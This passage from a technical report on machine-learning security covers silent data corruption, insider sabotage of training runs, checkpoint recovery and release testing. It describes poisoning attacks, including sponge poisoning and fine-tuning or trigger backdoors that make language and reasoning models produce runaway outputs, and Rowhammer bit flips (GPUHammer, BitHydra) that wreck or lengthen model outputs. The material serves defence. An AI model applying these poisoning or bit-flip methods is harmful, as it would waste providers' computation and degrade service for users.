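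Duplication can fail if both machines come from the same pool of strangers. If a quarter of the pool is malicious and machines are paired at random, about one pair in sixteen would consist of two attackers, who could agree on the same false answer. Duplication also turns a 30-day run into a 60-day one, a delay an attacker might want to cause. For a long run, it seems better to use SENTINEL throughout and have trusted machines repeat a small random share of the work, plus everything done by workers who already have points against them. Spot checks alone would be too slow, because some attacks ruin a run within a few steps, but over time they could expose workers whose small errors stay below SENTINEL's thresholds.

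## Detecting corruption during a training run and recovering

Even a provider that trains only on its own machines, and so receives no gradients from outsiders, can lose a training run. A machine may crash. A faulty chip may return wrong numbers without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Someone with access may alter the training code or a checkpoint, by mistake or on purpose. Crashes are by far the most common problem and the easiest to repair. The others can continue for weeks while the run appears normal, and a saboteur can make deliberate damage look like an ordinary fault.

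### How often large runs fail

In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 GPUs. That is one about every three hours. (Later papers often quote 2.78 hours. Over 54 days, that would make 466 interruptions, so the figure apparently includes planned stops.)

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* covers many more runs: 778,135 language-model training jobs over three months.

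| Type of incident | Count | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure with a clear error message or exit code | 39,687 | 71.7% | GPU software errors, overloaded processors, full disks |
| Failure without a clear signal | 6,096 | 11.0% | Jobs that hang, slowdowns, invalid numbers |
| Manual restart | 9,582 | 17.3% | Changes to code or data |

When a failure produces a clear error message, engineers usually detect it in about a minute and trace it to a machine in 2 to 15 minutes. Failures without one take much longer. One hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and finding the machines behind one case of silent corruption took more than eight hours of stress tests.

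ByteDance's recovery system, ByteRobust, acts without waiting for an exact diagnosis. When a job hangs, it compares what all the processes are executing and treats the majority as healthy. It removes the whole group of machines that contains the outliers, replaces them with spares and restarts the job. Some of the removed machines are probably fine, but leaving thousands of GPUs idle during an investigation would waste more computing time.

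The manual restarts, which average more than 100 a day, matter for security because each is an opportunity to introduce a change that nobody else has examined.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. Its statement, quoted in English by Futurism, said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in the commercial technology team. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

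Online posts claimed that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars, which ByteDance called exaggerated (TechNode, 2024). The BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project* adds that ByteDance denied the damage exceeded $10 million. The headline of Rogelberg's (2024) article, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, nevertheless gave the $10 million figure as fact.

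That November, ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a Beijing court accepted the case, according to the South China Morning Post. The company alleged that the intern, unhappy with how it allocated resources, had tampered with code in June and July, according to a second report by TechNode (2024). A Reuters story in The Star, *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), describes the target as the company's infrastructure for training large language models. That description is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that its large models were not involved.

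The dismissal and the company's general account of the reason for it are confirmed, but the method and the size of the damage are not. The lawsuit's claims are one side's allegations. If the lawsuit's dates are right, the tampering went on for weeks, so undoing all of it would have required a checkpoint from before June.

An insider can learn which alarms exist and what their thresholds are, so detection alone is a weak defence against one. For a large run, the provider should require a second person to approve every code change and should check that each machine is running the approved version. It should also keep the logs where the people who run the training cannot edit them. ByteRobust records every code change in a database, which at least lets investigators reconstruct who changed what. Approval slows a team that restarts its jobs many times a day, so it seems reasonable to exempt small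 experiments.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Error-correcting codes in GPU memory repair most flipped bits but do not cover mistakes in arithmetic. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that looked for such mistakes during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three had caused a visible training failure.

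That is about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on 10,000 GPUs. Google estimated a similar rate for its Gemini models, one incident every one to two weeks. Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption, which is one every nine days.

Testing hardware beforehand catches only some faulty chips. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the cases, while 40% appeared after about a year in service, as the circuits aged. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because a defect may affect only one operation and one range of values. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a faulty GPU, and the loss went wrong in only one run.

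Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on machines that a cloud platform had withdrawn from service because of silent data corruption. The models' weights could drift far from those of a healthy run even when the loss curve looked normal.

### What each warning sign can miss

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested the signs of corruption by deliberately causing faults. They trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights on one GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. A computer stores a number much like scientific notation, with a sign, some digits and an exponent that sets its size. In the first tests, flipping a sign or digit bit had no noticeable effect on the finished model. Flipping an exponent bit,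 however, could make a number thousands of times larger.

The loss, the obvious number to watch, is insensitive to corruption. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%, the loss at first moved by less than 5%, and the difference later became harder to see. The loss also spikes occasionally in healthy runs. In one case at ByteDance, engineers ran the same job ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss spiked in only some of the runs, at different steps. This suggested a hardware fault, since a software bug would usually cause a failure at the same place each time.

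The gradient norm is the length of the gradient. In Altenbernd and colleagues' tests, the norm was normally about 2, but some faults in the backward pass, the stage that computes gradients, made it jump to between 100 and infinity. Faults in the forward pass, which computes the model's output, left the norm unchanged.

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, can hide the worst jumps in a gradient's length, or norm. Like norm-bounding, it shrinks a long gradient by multiplying it by the limit divided by its length. If the length is infinite, this factor is zero, so the whole gradient becomes zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. When thousands of workers average their gradients, a single faulty chip can waste everyone's work for that step. Engineers should therefore record the norm before clipping. Turning clipping off would be worse, because one enormous gradient can then freeze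 the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, and permanently stop the training.

Attention logits are the scores that determine how much weight a language model gives to each earlier token. They normally change smoothly, so a sudden jump is strong evidence of corruption. But in the fault tests, they jumped only when the fault affected the operation that computes them.

NaN ("not a number") is the value a computer returns for an undefined operation such as infinity minus infinity. A NaN during training is a clear sign of a problem, but it is rare, accounting for 148 of ByteDance's 55,365 incidents. It also doesn't reveal the cause, since corruption, bad data and faulty code all produce it.

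Disagreement between replicas is the most sensitive sign of corruption, but comparing the workers' weights after an update is not enough, because the workers have already averaged the bad gradient into every copy. Zheng and colleagues' SDCHunter system divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same batches, and compares hashes (short fingerprints) of the values that pass between stages of the model.

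This works only if healthy machines produce identical results down to the last bit. They normally don't, because rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. ByteDance kept the order the same throughout its training. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on defective GPUs from production and on faults they injected themselves.

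| Method | Defective GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average delay | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss or gradient norm | 25% | 16% and 17% | 127 and 109 steps | 0% |
| Limits on the optimizer's running averages | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 steps | 3.9% |
| Saving and comparing every value | 100% | 100% | None | Over 1,000% |

The 100% figure for SDCHunter covers only GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as defective. In production, engineers run SDCHunter after something else has raised suspicion. It also can't detect a saboteur who changes the code or data for the whole cluster, because both halves of the cluster would compute the same wrong result and their hashes would match.

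### Recomputing a suspect step

Going back to a checkpoint discards all the work since the save. Altenbernd and colleagues tried to catch a bad update early enough to repeat just one step. They measured R_t, the typical size of the weight changes at step t in whichever group of weights changed most, and flagged a step if

|R_t − R_{t−1}| > μ / (α√ΔG_t)

Here μ is the average change in R during the warm-up phase, ΔG_t is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping, and α sets the sensitivity. At the paper's setting of α = 0.05, the threshold is 20μ when the norm rises by 1 and 2μ when it rises by 100. The detector also flags any infinite or NaN norm.

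They then trained for 10,000 steps with a fault about once every 100 steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 for the smallest model, from 3.25 to 3.37 for one with 350 million weights, and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the largest. On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. When the program recomputed every flagged step, all three models returned to their fault-free loss. Detection slowed training by about 1%.

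In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found faults that such a detector can easily miss. They corrupted the output of each part of the model in turn. Errors in the queries and keys, the vectors from which a model computes its attention logits, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end of training. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused bigger disturbances that faded.

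TrainSDC computes all queries and keys twice and compares fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it checks how much the signal grows within selected layers and compares each worker with the median of the others. If either check fails, it repeats the step.

TrainSDC protects gradients by changing their scale. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, has an exponent bit that is 0, and flipping that bit to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, so the gradient becomes 2⁻⁵, in which the same bit is already 1. A flip now divides the gradient by 65,536, and losing one tiny gradient does almost no harm. Before the update, the program divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ to restore their original scale.

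This slowed training by 1.65% on Llama 3.2-1B and by 6.76% on Qwen3-0.6B, two small open models that Xia and colleagues trained from random weights. They injected a fault at nearly every step. With ten corrupted values per fault, the Llama model's perplexity on held-out text ended 4.0 points too high without protection, 2.5 points too high with Altenbernd and colleagues' detector, and practically unchanged with TrainSDC. With 100,000 corrupted values per fault, unprotected training collapsed, while TrainSDC kept the rise in perplexity to about 0.17. Much of the protection against small faults came from the scaling. In a separate test, the comparison between workers caught only 17 of 48 small faults on the Llama model and 7 of 48 on Qwen.

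Xia and colleagues also measured the slowdown from the older detector at 11% to 12%, rather than 1%. Different set-ups may explain the gap. The detector does a fixed amount of work per step, so it would slow a run with shorter steps by a larger percentage, and Altenbernd and colleagues' steps took as long as 11.7 seconds. A provider should measure the slowdown on its own jobs before choosing a detector.

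Both teams switched the faults off during recomputation, so the second attempt always succeeded. But faults in real chips can persist. Every incident that AEGIS confirmed came from a lasting defect that recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later, and some of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs failed in every replay. If a chip produces the same error twice, the two results agree and the check passes. Repeating the step on a different GPU avoids this but requires moving the data.

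AEGIS repeats fewer calculations by checking sums first. To check a product C = AB, it adds up each row of C and compares the totals with A multiplied by the row sums of B. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93. This check takes far less work than multiplying A by B again. AEGIS recomputes a product only if the totals differ by a suspicious amount, and it does so while the GPU would otherwise be idle. Training already computes some results twice to save memory, and AEGIS also compares the two copies.

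In production it checked only a sample of the multiplications, which kept the slowdown to 0.86%. On eight machines with known faults, it detected all eight over repeated runs, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found two. It also exposed a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory. A saboteur's change would trigger the same alarm only if it made two versions of a calculation give different results.

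### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely wastes work after a crash. Let s be the time that training pauses for each save, τ the time between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share s/τ of the run. A failure at a random moment destroys half an interval of work on average, which costs a further τ/(2M). The total is

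lost share = s/τ + τ/(2M)

The minimum is where the derivative, −s/τ² + 1/(2M), equals zero. This gives

τ = √(2sM)

and a lost share of √(2s/M). If a save takes 2 minutes and the run fails every 3 hours, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes, and the run loses about 15% of its time. Cutting the save to 10 seconds shortens the interval to about 8 minutes and the loss to 4%. Time spent detecting the failure and restarting comes on top. At ten minutes per failure, that adds almost 6% whatever the interval.

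Saving faster helps more than precisely tuning the interval between saves. ByteRobust copies each machine's part of the model into another machine's memory while the network is idle, which lets it save at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%. Because ByteRobust may remove a whole group of machines at once, it puts each copy on a machine that shares no group with the original.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

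The formula assumes that failures arrive at random. An attacker who can crash the run will do so just before a save, which destroys a whole interval of work instead of half an interval on average. The share of the run lost becomes s/τ + τ/M. In the example where saves take 2 minutes, the same number of failures wastes 22% of the run instead of 15%. Re-optimising for this case shortens the interval to √(sM), or 19 minutes, but reduces the loss by only about one percentage point. If saves take 10 seconds, the worst-case loss is about 6%.

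Those figures are still based on an attacker who can cause only one crash every three hours. If he can crash the run before every save, it never completes a checkpoint and makes no progress. Saving at random times helps against outsiders, though an insider may be able to see when a save is due. The timing of the crashes can also reveal the attack. A random crash has a 10% chance of falling in the last tenth of an interval, so five such crashes in a row would happen by chance only once in 100,000 times.

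The formula also assumes someone notices the failure at once. When corruption is silent, every checkpoint saved after it began contains the damage. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU whose errors show in the loss only once in 10,000 steps will corrupt at least ten checkpoints before anyone notices. A team that keeps only its three latest checkpoints, saved 27 minutes apart, cannot recover from corruption that began more than about 80 minutes ago.

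Keeping every checkpoint is expensive, since a large model's checkpoint can take up terabytes and a 90-day run that saves one every 27 minutes produces 4,800 of them. A provider could keep every checkpoint from the last three hours, one a day from the last month and one a week from the whole run, about 50 in all. Older checkpoints would be further apart, so recovering from an old problem would mean repeating up to a week of extra training.

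The provider should also sign the checkpoints it keeps. A digital signature is a code that stops matching the file if anyone alters it. The signing key and the stored files must be out of reach of the accounts that run the training. Otherwise, an insider could sign a false checkpoint or delete the good ones. Copies in the memory of the training machines, like ByteRobust's, don't meet this condition, so a long run also needs a separate store. A model that was corrupt before it was saved still gets a valid signature, so the provider should test each long-term checkpoint on a holdout set and store the score with it.

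### Stop, isolate, replay and compare

When an alarm suggests corruption, the program can first repeat the suspect step on other hardware. If that doesn't show whether the step was corrupted, engineers should stop the run before it writes more bad checkpoints or deletes old ones. They need to preserve the batch, the random seeds, the code version and the list of machines, because a rare fault may reappear only under those conditions.

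ByteRobust isolates the cause by trying quick remedies first. It removes machines that its live checks have identified as faulty. If they find none, it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests. If those find nothing, it restarts the job, in case the fault was temporary. If the run fails again, it undoes recent code changes. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, it resolved 32.5% of failures by removing machines after live checks, 22.7% by restarting and 9.2% by undoing code changes.

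This order of steps suits accidents, but an automatic restart after sabotage may only give the attacker another try. The system should therefore count unexplained restarts and alert a person after a few. Undoing recent code changes removes a malicious change only if that change makes the run fail. If engineers suspect an insider, they should also suspend the accounts that could have made the change before resuming the run.

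Only 1.2% of the failures required ByteRobust's last resort, which is to replay the job on small groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and number 13 is faulty. ByteRobust first divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, which identifies machine 13 as the faulty one because it is the only machine in both failed groups.

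The method depends on the fault appearing in both replays. If a defect appears once in 10,000 attempts, Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding it by replay alone would take about as much computation as training three complete models. SDCHunter shortens the search by comparing hashes instead of waiting for a visible failure. It typically replays fewer than 100 steps, removes the suspect group and lets training resume within an hour, while engineers separately look for the faulty GPU.

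The team still has to decide which checkpoint to restart from. Engineers can test a checkpoint by loading the one before it, repeating the training between the two with reviewed code on trusted machines, and comparing the result with the stored file. If training is deterministic, they should match exactly. The replay has to divide the calculation the same way as the original run. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

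If someone changed the code and left it changed, replays will match the saved checkpoints for every interval before the change and for none after it. Engineers can find the change by halving the range with each test, which takes at most six tests for 50 checkpoints. An intermittent hardware fault leaves no such boundary. An interval during which the chip worked will match even if it started from a corrupt checkpoint, so engineers need an unbroken series of matches from a checkpoint they already trust. The team has to check separately for tampered data, because a correct replay on the same data reproduces the damage exactly.

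## Testing the model before release and while it serves

Replay cannot expose poisoned data, so the provider also has to test each new spam classifier before it replaces the old one.

### How many test messages are enough

A classifier's measured accuracy depends partly on which messages happen to be in the holdout set. If its true accuracy is p and the set has n messages, the standard error of the measurement is

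√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 test messages and 0.30 with 10,000. Suppose the old classifier scored 90% on one random sample and the new one scores 88% on another. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or 1.34 points with 1,000 messages in each sample. Two equally good classifiers would show a fall at least this large about one time in 15, so the fall may be due to chance. With 10,000 messages in each sample, the standard error of the difference is 0.42 points, and the probability of such a fall is about one in a million.

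Testing both classifiers on the same messages can give a clear result from a smaller sample. Suppose they differ on 40 of 1,000 messages, and the old one is right on 30 of these and the new one on 10. Accuracy has again fallen by two points, but the standard error is now √40/1,000, or 0.63 points, because the other 960 messages don't affect the difference. The advantage shrinks as the classifiers disagree more often.

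The provider must also decide what to do when the result is unclear. If it blocks a release only when it is confident that the new model is worse, almost any model will pass when the test set is tiny. It is safer to require evidence that any loss is smaller than a set limit, such as half a point. If the old and new classifiers are each tested on their own sample of 10,000 and score the same, the new one could still plausibly be 0.7 points worse, so it would fail. Samples of 20,000 would be just large enough for it to pass.

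Overall accuracy can hide damage to one group of users. If 1% of the mail is in Finnish and the new classifier misfiles all of it, overall accuracy falls by a point at most. The provider needs an accuracy threshold for each important group, and enough messages from that group to test against it. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 Finnish messages, which gives a standard error of three points, so the provider should collect extra Finnish messages. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a good classifier fails at least one test 64% of the time. Retesting each failed group on new messages is a simple way to reduce these false alarms.

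### When the test data are poisoned too

A holdout set is often a random tenth of the collected data. If attackers have poisoned that data, the holdout set is poisoned too, and testing on it can favour a poisoned classifier. Suppose they have marked a bank's legitimate messages as spam, and these messages make up 5% of the data. A classifier that learns to mark the bank's mail as spam can score 100%, while one that classifies it correctly can't score above 95%.

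The labels in the holdout set should come from people the provider trusts. Staff could label a random sample of recent mail from subscribers who have agreed to share it. Labeling 10,000 messages at 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, a modest amount of work for a set that every later release depends on.

Weekly retraining also lets an attacker degrade the classifier gradually. If the provider compares each classifier only with last week's and accepts a drop in accuracy of up to half a point, an attacker who lowers accuracy by 0.4 points a week can pass every test and reduce it by four points in ten weeks. A fixed minimum accuracy limits the total loss. The provider should also keep an old, trusted classifier and run it alongside each new one, on both the original holdout set and fresh trusted mail. If both classifiers do worse on the fresh mail, spam has probably changed, but if only the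 new one does, the provider should inspect the training data.

A classifier that passes can first run on copies of live mail without affecting anyone, then serve 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. At ten million messages a day, the 1% stage produces 100,000 results daily. Engineers should keep the old classifier and the code it needs ready throughout, so they can switch back within minutes. If poison may have entered the data over several months, they will need an older version as well. Staged release is good at catching general degradation but poor at catching a backdoor, because the attacker can hold back the trigger until everyone is using the new model.

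### Models trained to be slow

Accuracy tests don't measure how much computation a model uses. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that such tests can miss, because it makes a network use more energy on every input while its accuracy stays about the same.

Many of a network's neurons output zero for any given input, and some specialised chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Sponge poisoning trains the network to produce fewer zeros. In the share of training updates that the attacker controls, he replaces the usual loss L with

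L − λE, where E = Σ φ²/(φ² + σ)

Here φ is the output of one neuron and the sum covers all of them. With σ = 0.0001, a neuron adds nothing to E if its output is 0, and 0.99 if its output is 0.1, so E roughly counts the active neurons. Larger outputs add little more, so the attack can switch neurons on at low values that barely disturb the predictions. λ sets how much the attacker values energy use over accuracy. An older measure, based on the squared size of the outputs, made active neurons stronger instead of activating more of them. In one test, using it cut accuracy from 77% to 19% and reduced energy use.

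The table shows results for an attacker who controlled 15% of the updates. Energy is a percentage of what the network would use on a chip that skipped nothing.

| Images and network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Energy, clean | Energy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, ResNet-18 | 92.3% | 90.9% | 75% | 92% |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 71% | 96% |
| Faces, VGG16 | 77.1% | 79.7% | 63% | 98% |

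On the face images, the poisoned network used 57% more energy than the clean one and was slightly more accurate, so anyone choosing between them on accuracy would have picked the poisoned one. Controlling 5% of the updates worked about as well as controlling 15%. These energy figures come from a chip simulator. The attack removes the energy savings from skipping zeros, so it would not increase energy use on a chip that doesn't skip them. The attacker also has to influence the training, as a hired training company or a participant in federated learning could. Sending the provider e-mail would not be enough. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) applied the same training method to lightweight networks for mobile devices, where extra energy use drains the battery.

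A buyer could set a maximum energy use in the contract, but the attacker can lower λ to stay just below it. The buyer also can't easily tell what energy use is normal, since the clean networks in these tests ranged from 63% to 77%. Cinà and colleagues repaired poisoned networks by training them further with the sign of λ reversed. This cut the faces network's energy from 98% to 56%, but the traffic-sign network's only from 96% to 91%. Because a proper repair took as much computation as training a new model, they recommend throwing away the poisoned one.

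An attacker can waste far more of a language model's computation by making its output longer. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first asked seven models for very long outputs. The answers averaged less than 2,000 tokens, apparently because models rarely write more than the longest answer in their fine-tuning data. The researchers then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on ten examples, one of which had an extremely long, repetitive answer. This cost less than a dollar. The average output on requests for repetition rose from about 500 or 600 tokens to the limit of 16,384.

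On ordinary questions, GPT-4o's quality scores stayed the same and its answers became slightly shorter, so standard tests would not have revealed the change. However, the one bad example was a tenth of the data and might have much less effect among thousands. Given how the attack works, an easy precaution is for the provider to remove answers longer than its service will ever need before fine-tuning, and to check that every example ends with the marker that tells the model to stop. This wouldn't help with a ready-made model from a malicious publisher, who can train it to keep generating text whenever a trigger appears.

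Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give an attacker a less conspicuous way to add tokens. Yi and Fei (2025), in *BadReasoner*, had another language model insert redundant checks into correct solutions and trained on the result. Repeating the trigger more often lengthened the reasoning, up to several times its normal length, without making the final answers less accurate. In tests of *BadThink* (2025) on mathematics problems, the trigger made 94% of outputs more than twice the normal median length, compared with 20% for an attack that changed only the prompt. The triggered outputs often ran to well over 10,000 tokens.

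### Measuring energy, length and latency

These attacks call for three more release tests, each comparing the new model with a trusted one on the same inputs. Engineers should measure energy per input on the type of chip that will serve the model, because sponge poisoning may have no effect on a different type. They should record the mean, P50, P95 and P99 output length, including intermediate reasoning, and the share of outputs that reach the output cap. They should also measure latency under realistic load, since a model that is fast on an idle machine may cause long queues on a busy one.

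A change in average length is easier to detect than a small fall in accuracy. If summaries average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, testing each model on 1,000 messages gives a standard error of about 9 tokens for the difference. A 10% increase, or 30 tokens, would be more than three times the standard error and therefore easy to detect.

Detecting rare runaway outputs takes a larger test. If none of 10,000 outputs reaches the cap, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. At ten million messages a day, there could still be about 3,000 runaway outputs daily. Besides ordinary mail, the test should include requests for long lists and repetition, because Gao and colleagues' poisoned models behaved normally on everything else.

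*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "overthinking", in which the model stays on the task and eventually stops, from "unbounded drift", in which it strays from the task and may loop. Counting outputs that reach the length cap catches most drift but can miss overthinking, which can triple the computation a request uses and still stay below the cap.

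The provider can't expect a release test to find a secret trigger, so it has to keep measuring after release. Each day it could take the requests that produced the 100 longest outputs and run them on the previous model. If the previous model finishes quickly, the new weights are suspect. If it also runs long, the request itself is more likely the cause, since some inputs slow down even an untampered model.

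### Weights that change after release

A model can pass every test and then suffer damage in memory. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of cells repeatedly and very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They could flip only eight bits in the four sections of memory they attacked, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model.

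The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes, as it does in training. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight made that weight enormous and cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flipping lower bits had little effect. The attacker needed to run code on the same card as the victim and steer the victim's weights into a vulnerable part of memory, and error correction had to be off. Under those conditions, an average of about eight attempts across five models destroyed nearly all the accuracy.

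*BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for bit flips that make a language model write too much. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, including the one that ends the output. BitHydra alters only the weights behind the end token's score. The model then rarely produces that token, but the relative scores of all other tokens stay the same, so the text can remain fluent. In ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion weights, one to four flips made the output reach the 2,048-token cap on 90% to 100% of test prompts. For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, a single flip raised the average output from 260 tokens to 2,048. Everyone who uses the damaged copy gets these long answers, and the attacker doesn't have to send or pay for any requests.

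The attack requires flipping exactly the right bits, which is much harder than ruining accuracy. If Llama 3 stores each weight in eight bits, the weights for the end token contain about one in two million of the model's bits, so a random fault would almost never hit them. An attacker who knows the weights and can control where they sit in memory has better odds, especially since newer attacks produce many more flips.

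### Error correction, checks and reloading

Error-correcting memory is the obvious protection against single bit flips. On the A6000, it repairs one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. In the GPUHammer tests, turning on error correction slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. The protection seems worth that overhead on any card shared with strangers.

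Error correction is no longer sufficient by itself. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four types of NVIDIA workstation card with error correction off, compared with about 16 in the earlier work. With it on, they could still cause an uncorrectable double-bit error on an A6000 about once every 1.02 hours, which crashed the card. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, availability falls to 1.02/(1.02 + 0.3), or 77.3%. Each such error also uses up spare memory, and within 18 hours the card flagged itself as defective. Error correction can thus turn silent damage into an outage, which is usually better because engineers notice it. Triple-bit errors can still go undetected.

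The attack did not work on the newer cards tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the type common in data centres. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with isolation between the card and the host's memory, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each card. Giving the model its own card is the most direct protection, although it costs more when the model doesn't use the card's full capacity.

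Checksums can reveal changes that the memory's own error correction misses. The provider computes a cryptographic hash of the weights at release and later repeats the calculation on the copy in the card's memory, because checking the file on disk would miss changes in memory. A card that reads 700 gigabytes a second needs about 11 milliseconds to read an 8-gigabyte model, plus the time to compute the hash, so a check every minute or so may be practical. As with a signed checkpoint, a match doesn't show that the model was sound to begin with.

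Known-answer queries test the whole service from outside. The provider sends each copy of the model a few fixed requests and checks the answers and their length. If a BitHydra attack drives 90% of outputs to the maximum length, the chance that five independent queries all miss it is one in 100,000. Sending five queries to each of 100 copies every ten minutes adds 72,000 requests a day, or 0.7% of the traffic for a service that handles ten million. Five queries can't detect a two-point fall in accuracy, so the provider still needs checksums. An attacker who takes over the host can disable the checks running there, but the results of outside queries are harder to fake. GPUThor showed that such a takeover is possible even with error correction on.

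When a check fails, engineers should take that copy of the model out of service and load clean weights on another machine. Reloading on the same machine can bring back the damage, because an operating system often keeps recently used files in memory and, as Yan and colleagues explain, an attacker may have corrupted the version there instead of the one on disk. The provider should check the hash again after loading. Routine reloads would also limit how long unnoticed damage lasts, and a one-minute reload every six hours uses about 0.3% of capacity. Two attempts to make the weights more resistant to BitHydra, fine-tuning the model and clipping extreme weights, did little. On three models, 79% to 100% of prompts still reached the output-length cap.

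### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will turn some of these precautions into legal duties for high-risk systems. Software that screens job applications counts as high-risk, though an ordinary spam filter probably does not. Article 15, as published in 2024, requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers may use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. If the systems keep learning after release, developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and ready-made components.

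The article sets no numerical thresholds, and its list of attacks omits those that only slow a model down. However, it requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and slowing a system down seems to count as altering its performance.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. A company preparing for Article 15 now has to choose its own thresholds and be ready to justify them.

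## Keeping real-time perception within its deadline

A summary is usually still useful if it arrives three seconds late, but the same delay can cause a crash in a car that steers by camera. If the camera records 30 frames a second, the software has about 33 milliseconds to find the vehicles and pedestrians in each frame before the next one arrives. This is a hard deadline, which means that a correct answer after it counts as a failure.

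At 108 kilometres an hour, a car with a camera running at 30 frames per second travels one metre per frame, so a single late frame rarely matters, but longer delays quickly become dangerous. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes tests that added artificial delay to driving models. With up to 100 milliseconds of delay, the models completed more than 91% of their routes. Performance fell sharply at around 150 milliseconds, and at 200 they completed fewer than 9% of routes and collided on at least 83%. Another vehicle would have different limits, because acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and control software.

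### Chips that skip zeros and networks that stop early

Some chips save energy by skipping zeros. The sponge poisoning of Cinà and colleagues prevents this, but it requires tampering with training. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents inputs that have this effect on an untampered network. An attacker who knows the network's weights can use gradients to find an image that produces fewer zeros inside it. An attacker who can only send queries can use a genetic algorithm. In each round, the algorithm measures the time or energy that each image in a pool needs, keeps the 10% that need the most, then combines and alters them for the next round.

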